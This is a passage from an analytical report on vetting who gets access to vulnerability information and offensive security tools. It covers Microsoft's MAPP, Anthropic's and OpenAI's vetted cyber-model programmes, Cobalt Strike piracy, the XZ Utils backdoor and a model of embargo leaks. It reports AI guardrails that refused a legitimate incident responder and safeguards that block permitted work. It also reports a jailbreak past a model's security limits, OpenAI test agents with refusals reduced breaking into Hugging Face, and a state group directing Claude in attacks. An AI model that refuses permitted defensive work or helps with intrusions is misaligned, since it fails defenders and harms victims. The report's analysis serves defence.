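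Applicants must also tell Microsoft about any obligation to report flaws to third parties. This requirement resembles the certificate that Patrakov suggested for linux-distros, but Microsoft does not expel companies that disclose such an obligation. Its list of partners still includes Alibaba, Antiy and Baidu.

The new terms matter most for members that used to get five days' notice, because China's two-day reporting deadline fell well before the patch's release. For members that got 24 hours' notice, the deadline fell after the release. But companies can report sooner than required, and the FDD brief claims that many Chinese companies volunteer flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security in exchange for financial benefits. Under the current terms, even a company that reported immediately could give the ministry only a general description six hours before the patch's public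 release.

The restriction would have kept the Remote Desktop file from DPTech. It could not have prevented the Exchange attacks of January 2021, and it would have helped in the SharePoint case only if the source was a member in a country with a reporting law. It also does not address government pressure that isn't written into law. A former member told Bloomberg in 2021 that many MAPP companies were presumed to have at least informal ties to their countries' security services. A company with such ties can still get five days' notice and the proof of concept if its country has no reporting law.

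Giving Chinese security firms only a general description of a flaw leaves people who rely on their products less protected, including some outside China. Mei Danowski, a researcher who writes about China's cybersecurity industry, told The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that two of the country's oldest firms, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, have large global businesses. Such firms have to wait for the patch and compare the files, as everyone did before 2008. Protection then arrived hours or days after the patch's release, and attackers are faster now. Firms that used the test files carefully have lost more than those that only copied a pattern from them.

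Microsoft may also learn less about attacks, because members report them to it. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos said in 2021 that Microsoft used the programme to its own advantage, even though partnering with companies in countries such as China carried risks. The current terms still require Chinese members to submit reports, but they get less in return and so have less reason to be thorough.

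Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unfamiliar with the details of the changes or the suspected leaks, and urged countries to deal with cybersecurity through dialogue and cooperation. In 2021, when reporters asked about Exchange, China's foreign ministry said the country opposed all cyberattacks and warned against "groundless speculation".

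A Chinese member cannot regain the fuller warnings through good conduct. Microsoft rewards a good record with access to higher tiers, but only if no law obliges the member to report flaws. A Chinese firm that has kept every secret since 2008 therefore gets the same six hours' warning as one that has just joined.

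## Vetting the users of restricted AI security models

A hosted AI model stays under its provider's control after a user is admitted, unlike the files that Microsoft sends to MAPP members. Anthropic and OpenAI both give security teams access to hosted models. Anthropic started by choosing a few dozen organisations for Project Glasswing, while OpenAI started by checking the identity of people who applied to Trusted Access for Cyber. By late 2026 both companies had tiered programmes with similar rules.

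### Chosen partners and verified applicants

OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals when they used its models for security work, and a few organisations got access to more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave users in the highest ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained for security tasks.

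Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and describes about 40 other members as organisations that build or maintain critical software. It does not explain what Anthropic checked before admitting them. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

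The two companies were responding to much the same danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely, whereas OpenAI wanted to get its tools to as many defenders as possible while keeping attackers out. Anthropic's approach left fewer users to monitor but excluded many legitimate organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reported that Mozilla, which had access, used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser by 21 April. Software makers outside the programme had to look for flaws with weaker models.

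On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA had received access. If that is right, ENISA got access about two months after private companies in the United States, which had been using the model since April.

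In August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product that scans their code and suggests patches. This gave them some of the model's ability without unrestricted access to it. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a much larger Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into its highest tier. Independent researchers with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply for access to the Mythos models.

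### What applicants have to show

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access. The table compares its two tiers with Anthropic's three, as their terms stood at the end of 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as incident response and checking patches | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
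| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Separate approval, with stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as incident response and malware analysis | Identity or business details, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | A record of security testing, and background checks on staff |
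| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |

Vetting for the lowest tiers is mostly an identity check. An individual applying for Defense Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes their work, shows a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A criminal with a genuine passport could get through, but Anthropic would know who they were, which may deter some people.

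Red Team Access requires evidence of skill and reputation, some of which comes from other groups' vetting. A security firm can qualify for consideration by showing that it is a full member of FIRST, which means two sponsors have backed it and someone has visited its premises. It can instead show a recent credit for discovering a published flaw, but this is much weaker evidence of good character, and AI tools have made such credits easier to earn. Anthropic would refuse Hangzhou DPTech, the firm Microsoft expelled from MAPP, because it is Chinese, but a similar firm elsewhere might pass.

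Anthropic also requires a background check on the people who will use the model, which the AI coalitions' published rules do not require. The applicant organisation attests that it has carried out these checks, so their quality depends on the applicant. For the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only people on the team named in its application. If it exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

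Both companies try to stop users from sharing or losing their credentials. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its rule on physical keys, while organisations follow separate rules. Anthropic already bars software keys for the two higher tiers on its developer platform, and from 15 December it will bar them for Defense Access too. These keys let a program use the model without anyone logging in, so anyone who steals one can also use the model.

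Specialized Access has the strictest review, which Anthropic conducts with the US government. Anthropic has no target for how long the review takes. The government's role may reassure an American power company, but a foreign one has to accept that the US government will help decide whether it gets the model.

### Monitoring, customers and removal

By default, Anthropic keeps users' prompts to a Mythos model and its answers for 30 days. Its programme also requires that staff can review requests flagged by an automated system. The stored records can be sensitive. For example, a bank that asks the model to examine its payment software creates a list of the bank's unfixed flaws, and it may not want an AI company to hold a copy.

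Some customers with an existing exemption can use the models without Anthropic keeping any data. Anthropic can presumably still block their requests as they arrive, but it has less to examine if it becomes suspicious later. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, described a system meant to combine automated monitoring with zero data retention, in which customers would store the records on infrastructure they control. The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

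OpenAI handles data retention separately from admission. A project that stores no data must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, and it must send its requests from approved internet addresses.

Monitoring is a poor way to tell whether a user has permission to test a system. A request to break into a hospital's server looks much the same whether or not the hospital hired the person who sent it. OpenAI allows tests only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test beforehand, but both companies largely have to trust what users tell them about permission.

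Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict what a vetted company can do for its customers, who have not been vetted. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, plus independent research such as hunting bugs for rewards. A security firm needs a second approval to use the model on a client's behalf, and the client may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI bans customer-facing use under Daybreak and refers such firms to a partner programme.

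Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and one of its stated grounds for removal is serving customers without approval. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak lists prohibited uses but gives no procedure for suspending a user. Neither company's published terms give figures for misuse, suspensions or shared accounts among verified users. Such figures would be hard to interpret, since few suspensions could mean either that vetting works or that monitoring misses misuse.

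### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online chat began using Mythos Preview without permission. When Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, the group still had access. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location with help from information leaked earlier from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

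Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the unauthorised users had built simple websites and that, according to Bloomberg's source, they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

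Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group almost certainly had access. The account of what it did with the model is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person. Records of the group's requests could confirm or disprove that account, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry.

Checks on Glasswing's partners could not have stopped these people, because they did not come in through a partner. The contractor had access so that it could evaluate models for Anthropic, which made it a supplier rather than an organisation chosen to defend critical software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* faulted the reliance on vendors' environments instead of technical controls. If access had been limited to named people on approved devices, the contractor's acquaintances would have found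 the model much harder to use.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a sensible worry about a growing programme, although this group got in another way. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this group broke in.

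The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly throughout those two weeks. Monitoring for attacks would probably have missed people making simple websites, but checking who was connecting, and from where, might have caught them. Anthropic's current rules on keys, devices and sign-in address this weakness for customers, but the programme's terms do not cover Anthropic's own contractors.

### One model, with and without safeguards

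Anthropic wrote on 2 June that releasing Mythos-class models generally would require highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it announced the public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

Anthropic made this possible with a fairly blunt safeguard. Requests that involved cybersecurity, or certain other risky subjects such as biology, were passed to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that this affected under 5 per cent of sessions. Most people would therefore never notice the switch, but people who worked in security would encounter it often.

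The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting no longer determines who can use the model, only whose security requests it will answer in full. An unvetted user can buy access to Fable and try to bypass its safeguards, and a working jailbreak would give them some of the capabilities that vetted users had to apply for. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it learns of it.

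The restriction still matters most for turning flaws into attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an attacker must both find a weakness and build an exploit for it, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5, a later public model, similarly let anyone search source code for flaws but block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches of compiled programs. An expert attacker could write an exploit by hand for a flaw found with Opus 5, but someone with less skill would need another model.

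Restricting access to the Mythos models themselves limits misuse for less time than it might seem. On Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic sells to the public, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. It had thus overtaken Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could access, but the safeguards on Opus 5.5 kept the public from using that ability.

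Models that anyone can download limit the value of the safeguards. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cited a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8, the model that handled Fable's risky requests. Refusing help at that level delays an attacker only for about the time it takes to download GLM-5.2.

### Defenders who were refused

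In mid-June the US government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a jailbreak that got past Fable's limits on security tasks. It first banned foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 became unavailable even to organisations that Anthropic had vetted.

By 14 June, more than 40 security specialists had signed a letter of protest, including Luta Security head Katie Moussouris and Sophos chief executive Joe Levy. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quoted their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The government lifted the controls about two weeks after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, but its announcement about Mythos 5 covered only a set of US organisations. A trustworthy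 European hospital group could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still lost access to the model, just as vouching by openEuler's team could not override a law.

In the clearest case of a defender being wrongly refused, closed models would not help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to submit large quantities of the attackers' real commands and exploit code to the models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed the refusals on guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

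Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It did not say how long the refusals had delayed it. The harm was probably modest, because the company's business is hosting AI models and it could run a large one itself. A hospital with a three-person IT department might have had to respond to the same refusal by reading the logs by hand while the attackers were still in its network.

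Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts get flagged in the middle of an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would perform. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, though his company stated in its own disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

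The attack gives some grounds for that caution. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, were in an internal test with their refusals reduced and the usual blocking systems off. Vetting customers could not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was the user.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. Neither company's account suggests that Hugging Face had applied earlier and failed. The company was well known and would have been easy to verify, but nobody had yet verified it, so the models treated it as a possible attacker.

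Anthropic seems not to have replied publicly about the refusals, but it loosened its rules. It expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, and Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic had announced plans in June to expand its verification programme, so these changes may not have been a reaction to Hugging Face. It still warns approved users that its systems may block permitted work.

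Verified users in OpenAI's programme also still get refusals. Users with Daybreak Blue get fewer on older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards. If the best model refuses to analyse a piece of malware, a verified responder may therefore have to use an older one. OpenAI says it is working to extend the looser safeguards on Astra to these users.

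Neither company's terms show how many legitimate requests its safeguards block, so outsiders cannot weigh those blocked requests against the attacks prevented. The wait for approval makes the problem worse. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and a company that applied for Defense Access on discovering such an attack could wait two days for an answer even if Anthropic met its target. Companies therefore need to apply before they are attacked, and those without a security team are the least likely to think of it. Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence within the company.

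## Tools and code that anyone can obtain or change

A company that sells software for customers to run themselves lacks the control that an AI company has over a hosted model. Fortra, which makes the attack-simulation program Cobalt Strike, vets everyone who wants to buy it, but criminals have used unlicensed copies for about a decade. Open-source tools are also vulnerable because strangers can help write them. In 2024, someone who had spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer got a backdoor into test versions of several Linux distributions.

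### How Fortra vets buyers

Cobalt Strike puts an agent called Beacon on a machine in the network under test, and Beacon receives commands from a server the tester controls. Fortra wants Cobalt Strike to "differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so a criminal can use it in a real attack with few changes.

Fortra looks for signs of deception in every order and trial request, and checks foreign applicants against US sanctions lists. It also considers where applicants are and whether they have a plausible use for the program. Some applicants must sign a statement of permitted uses. The trial version is deliberately worse at evading defences, and the full version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates, which may let an investigator trace a file to a buyer.

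Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike and ran Strategic Cyber LLC, which sold the tool before Fortra took over. He described a trial request that seemed to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and its location raised no concern, but the company refused because it could not see why the department would need such a tool. A few days later, an oddly written follow-up arrived from an account named "Minolta Copier". Someone had apparently broken into the department's printer. The company would have let the applicant through if it had checked only the department's identity. Mudge thought the process was working but said it reduced the risk without eliminating it.

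### How criminals got copies anyway

Most criminals never applied for the program. Since the mid-2010s, they have downloaded pirated versions from illegal marketplaces and the dark web, according to the UK's National Crime Agency. The legal product comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the pirated versions. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that the program's source code leaked long ago. Brute Ratel C4, a commercial rival, has also leaked and circulated on criminal forums.

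MDSec, which sells a similar tool called Nighthawk, does not offer trial copies that run on the applicant's own machines. It considers such copies one of the most likely sources of leaks. It also sets a price and a minimum number of licences that only established testing teams are likely to consider. These terms make its vetting easier, but presumably also turn away small, honest firms.

Even if a maker checks its buyers carefully, a single leak can supply people it never checked. In 2021, attackers used an unlicensed copy of Cobalt Strike to help bring down Ireland's public health service. They had taken over more than 80 per cent of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated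 with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft had also seen attackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use unlicensed copies. Those governments could presumably buy their own tools, but investigators may find it harder to identify an attacker who uses a program that many criminals also use.

### The court order and the police action

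On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among health organisations, to disrupt the servers behind these attacks. Their case included copyright claims, because the criminals had altered and used Microsoft's and Fortra's code. The order let them ask internet providers and national response teams to take servers offline, which cuts the criminals' connection to the machines they have infected. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover.

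Police forces followed in the last week of June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led after more than two and a half years of preparation. Police and private partners acted against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the instances were offline by the end of the week.

The criminals still had Cobalt Strike and could rent new servers, so Fortra kept sending notices to hosting companies and automated part of the work. It also changed newer versions to block the methods criminals had used to crack older ones, but this did not affect copies already in circulation.

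### Did misuse fall by 80 per cent?

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra did not explain how it had measured this. ITPro described the figure as the number of copies observed each day, which would make it a count of copies running at any one time.

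Such a count can fall sharply even if criminals set up as many servers as before. If they start 100 servers a week and each survives for five weeks, about 500 are running on any given day. If investigators then start removing each server after one week, only about 100 are running, a fall of 80 per cent, although the criminals still start 100 a week. Fortra said that it now took less than a week on average to remove a server in the United States after detecting it, and less than two weeks worldwide, but gave no earlier figures for comparison.

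The organisation Spamhaus tracks the servers criminals use to control infected machines and counts how many it finds over a whole period. Its *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2023* (2023) provides a baseline because the last two quarters it covers end on the day of the court order. The table adds those quarters together, so it may count some servers twice. The table also shows Sliver, a free, open-source tool that does a similar job.

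| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | 4,839 | At least 256 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

Spamhaus found only about 15 per cent fewer Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2025 than before the court order, while Fortra announced its 80 per cent fall during the same period. Both figures could be right if the takedowns mainly shortened the time each server stayed online. That would still help victims, because an attacker who loses a server after a few days has less time to steal files or install ransomware.

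The large drop in Spamhaus' figures came a year later. *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reported that Sliver had overtaken Cobalt Strike as the most common program on these servers. Spamhaus left open whether this was due to the takedowns, a change in attackers' tactics or both. The total number of control servers fell by 30 per cent, so part of the drop may have been unrelated to Cobalt Strike.

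Sliver's growth offset a little under half of Cobalt Strike's decline in that half-year. Some attackers probably switched, although the counts do not track individual groups. Others may have moved to tools that Spamhaus detects less well. Silent Push found criminals using AdaptixC2, another free testing tool, and noted reports of its use in ransomware campaigns worldwide in 2025. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) still placed Cobalt Strike among the ten kinds of malware that the company's users submitted most often.

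### Metasploit, which needs no vetting

Metasploit is a free collection of exploits and tools for using them. Its owner, Rapid7, publishes it under an open-source licence and sells an extended version. More than half of the control servers for testing tools that Recorded Future found in 2025 ran Cobalt Strike. Metasploit came second, with just over 10 per cent. The two were much closer in 2020, when Cobalt Strike had 1,441 servers and Metasploit had 1,122, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. If vetting kept Cobalt Strike away from attackers, Metasploit ought to be the more common of the two in attacks.

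These figures include honest testers as well as criminals, and each research company finds different servers. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also ranked Cobalt Strike first in 2025, with more than 6,000 internet addresses, but ranked Sliver second and Metasploit third. Recorded Future attributed Cobalt Strike's lead to its ease of use, its flexibility, the leaked source code and attackers' familiarity with it. Vetting may still have delayed Cobalt Strike's spread among criminals in the early years, but nobody can observe what would have happened without vetting.

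Fortra's control over Cobalt Strike helped more with enforcement than with screening buyers. The company could tell a court that criminals had stolen its software. The makers of Sliver and Metasploit can't make that argument about someone who only copies and runs their tools, because their licences allow everyone to do so. Police can still seize a server that criminals use in an attack, whatever software it runs, but they first have to distinguish it from legitimate testers' servers. This is easier with Cobalt Strike because an unlicensed copy is itself a reason for suspicion.

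### The XZ Utils backdoor

An attacker can also change a tool's code in the project that publishes it. Frank Dickson, the IDC analyst who asked how the Open Secure AI Alliance would validate contributions, said in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* that people had already made malicious contributions to open source many times. The most patient known attempt targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in almost every Linux distribution.

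For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils. In October 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small patch, and many useful ones followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions.

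In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor in two parts. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression software. The script that extracted it was in the archive that distributions download to build their packages, but was missing from the public repository where developers read the code. Someone who read the whole repository would have seen strange test files but nothing that extracted code from them.

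When some distributions built their packages from this archive, the script put the harmful code into XZ's compression library. Their versions of SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely, loaded that library indirectly. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on the machine without logging in. Jia Tan also urged distributions to adopt the new version quickly.

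Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance after it had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other systems. While measuring the performance of a database, he noticed that SSH logins on a Debian machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ, told Debian and the distros list, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. He did not report the flaw to the XZ project, as coordinated disclosure would normally require, because one of its maintainers appeared to be responsible. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have been in stable releases running on a very large number of servers.

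### What a reputation check would have found

A reviewer would have seen that Jia Tan had an excellent record, with more than two years of regular, competent work that Collin could honestly have vouched for. The linux-distros tests of track record and reputation apply to distributions, but similar tests for individuals would mostly have favored someone who had built a record like Jia Tan's.

The warning signs were outside Jia Tan's work on XZ. Jia Tan had no known employer and almost no history online before 2021, and nobody in the project seems to have met them. The accounts that pressured Collin had hardly any other activity. In late 2021 Jia Tan had also persuaded another project, libarchive, to replace a safe way of printing error messages with a less safe one. Its maintainers reversed the change after the XZ backdoor came to light.

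Many honest volunteers also use pseudonyms and have no public career, so these signs would have justified a few questions rather than a refusal. REN-ISAC's rule that an employer must confirm each person's job might well have stopped Jia Tan, but it would also exclude students, hobbyists and people who hide their names for their own safety. A government could also get around the rule by supplying a convincing job and passport. Because of the attacker's patience and skill, many researchers suspect that a state was behind Jia Tan, but nobody has publicly proved who it was.

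Collin also had no staff to investigate volunteers. The attacker exploited his exhaustion, and requiring these checks would have given Collin more work. A second maintainer already known to the project would probably have protected XZ better, partly because the complaints about slow releases would have been less persuasive.

### Checks on contributors and code since 2024

Two weeks after Freund's discovery, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, warned of similar attempts. OpenJS had received a series of emails whose author asked to become a maintainer of a popular project to fix critical flaws, which the emails did not specify. The author had done little for the project before, and OpenJS refused. It also found a similar pattern at two projects it did not host. The suspected attackers had skipped the years of useful work, which made them much easier to recognise.

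In February 2025 OpenSSF published the Open Source Project Security Baseline, a voluntary list of controls at three levels. At the top level, for projects with many users, a project must review collaborators before giving them greater powers, and a second person must approve each change to the main code. As part of the review, OpenSSF suggests confirming collaborators' links to a trusted organisation. Releases must be signed from the middle level up. Debian and other distributions have separately worked on reproducible builds, which let outsiders rebuild a program from its source and check that the result is identical. These measures would have had mixed success against Jia Tan.

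| Check | Likely effect on the XZ backdoor |
|---|---|
| Review of a contributor before granting powers | Might have revealed that nobody knew who Jia Tan was |
| Approval of changes by a second person | Might have questioned the test files, but would have missed the script, which was only in the archive |
| Signed releases | None, because Jia Tan signed the harmful releases |
| Reproducible builds from the release archive | None, because everyone would have built the same backdoor |
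| Comparison of the archive with the repository | Would have shown the extra script |

Comparing a release archive with its repository works regardless of who the contributor is, and a distribution can do it without the maintainers' help. However, release archives often contain generated files that are legitimately missing from the repository, so someone must decide which differences are harmless. A rule requiring second approvals is hardest to follow where it matters most, because a project with one active maintainer has nobody else to ask. An attacker who controls several accounts could also supply the second reviewer.

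An attacker can also take over a trusted developer's account instead of earning trust. In September 2025 a fake security email tricked Josh Junon, a developer of widely used JavaScript packages, into giving up access to his account on npm, the main JavaScript package service. The attackers published versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug, with code that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Other developers noticed within hours. A background check on Junon would not have prevented the attack, because he was who he claimed to be. GitHub, which owns npm, responded with stricter login rules and shorter-lived publishing credentials.

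### The argument over open AI security tools

The Open Secure AI Alliance treats Hugging Face's trouble with closed models as one argument for open-weight models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models, which they can adapt to their own systems if the weights are open. NVIDIA adds that closed weights do not stop determined attackers from obtaining powerful AI.

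Advocates also argue that a broad community can inspect open models and repair their weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source code. The analogy is only partly right, because a programmer can read source code and point to the faulty line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers learn about mainly by testing how the model behaves. The argument applies better to the harness, the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools and limits what it may do. Like any other code, the harness can contain a backdoor, and outsiders can look for it.

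Critics object that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it. Advocates of open models largely accept this, and the Linux Foundation concedes that modified versions can also be hard to trace. NVIDIA proposes strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious use, careful evaluation and rapid repair. Evaluation before release can help, because the developer can still keep the weights private. The other measures depend on cooperation from people who have already downloaded the model. Criminals kept using old copies of Cobalt Strike after Fortra improved the new ones, and they could do the same with an old model.

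Enforcement would also be harder than it was for Cobalt Strike. Investigators found those copies because Beacon has to contact a server on the internet. An attacker who uses an open-weight model to write an exploit can run the model on a private machine with no outside connection. The attack may leave traces, but they may not show whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

This is one reason good counts of misuse are scarce. Bridewell reported that generative AI had sped up attackers' reconnaissance and exploit development in 2025 without replacing their established methods, but it did not separate open models from closed ones. Most of the available numbers are for tools built around models. In September 2025 the security firm Straiker reported that Villager, an AI-driven testing tool from a Chinese developer, had reached about 11,000 downloads in two months. Straiker feared that criminals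 would adopt it as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, but download counts do not show who used it or for what.

In early 2026, Amazon described an attacker of limited skill who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, mainly by exploiting weak passwords. The security firm Team Cymru then connected an IP address from the campaign to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that uses AI models to run attack tests. The firm found 21 addresses running the tool over about five weeks, far fewer than the 3,008 Sliver servers that Spamhaus found in six months. However, the two companies counted different things, and some of the 21 addresses may have belonged to honest testers.

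Attackers use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude mostly operated standard open-source security testing tools for the group. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. The group could still obtain the testing tools, as anyone can.

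## How group size, secrecy and rediscovery limit what vetting can do

An embargo can fail even if every member keeps quiet, because someone outside the group may find the same flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery. Vetting members does not prevent this, so its value depends partly on how often rediscovery happens.

### A simple model of an embargo

Suppose a group of n members learns of a flaw T days before the maintainers publish a fix. Each member has a probability p of leaking that flaw during the embargo. Meanwhile, outsiders who would publish the flaw or attack with it find it at an average rate of r per day. The chance that the flaw escapes early is:

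1 − (1 − p)^n × e^(−rT)

One member keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n members keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The factor e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718, is the probability that no such outsider finds the flaw in T days. The product of the two is the probability that the secret lasts, so the probability that it doesn't is 1 minus that product.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one member's leak does not make another's more likely and that what members do does not affect what outsiders find. The model also assumes that r stays the same throughout the embargo.

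As an example, a list might have 100 members, each with a 0.1 per cent chance (p) of leaking, and a 14-day embargo, the longest that linux-distros allows. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or r for a real group. Microsoft's programme gives a very rough idea of p. If about 80 companies received each of its 200 or so monthly rounds, there were about 16,000 chances for a leak. Counting only the one confirmed leak, p would be about 0.006 per cent per round. Including two suspected leaks would raise it to about 0.02 per cent, and it would be higher still if other leaks went unnoticed.

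| Change to the example | Chance of early escape if r = 0 | Chance if r = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 100, p = 0.1%, T = 14) | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Better vetting halves p | 4.9% | 52.8% |
| Group shrinks to 30 members | 3.0% | 51.8% |
| Embargo shortened to 7 days | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| Perfect vetting (p = 0) | 0% | 50.3% |

If outsiders never find the flaw, halving p nearly halves the risk. At a rediscovery rate of 5 per cent a day, halving p lowers the risk by only about two percentage points, and even perfect vetting leaves it above 50 per cent.

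This happens because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the sum np + rT. In the example, np is 0.1 and rT is 0.7, so members account for only an eighth of the total. When r is about 1 per cent a day, shortening the embargo by a week reduces the risk as much as removing 70 members, and more if r is higher.

### Where the model fails

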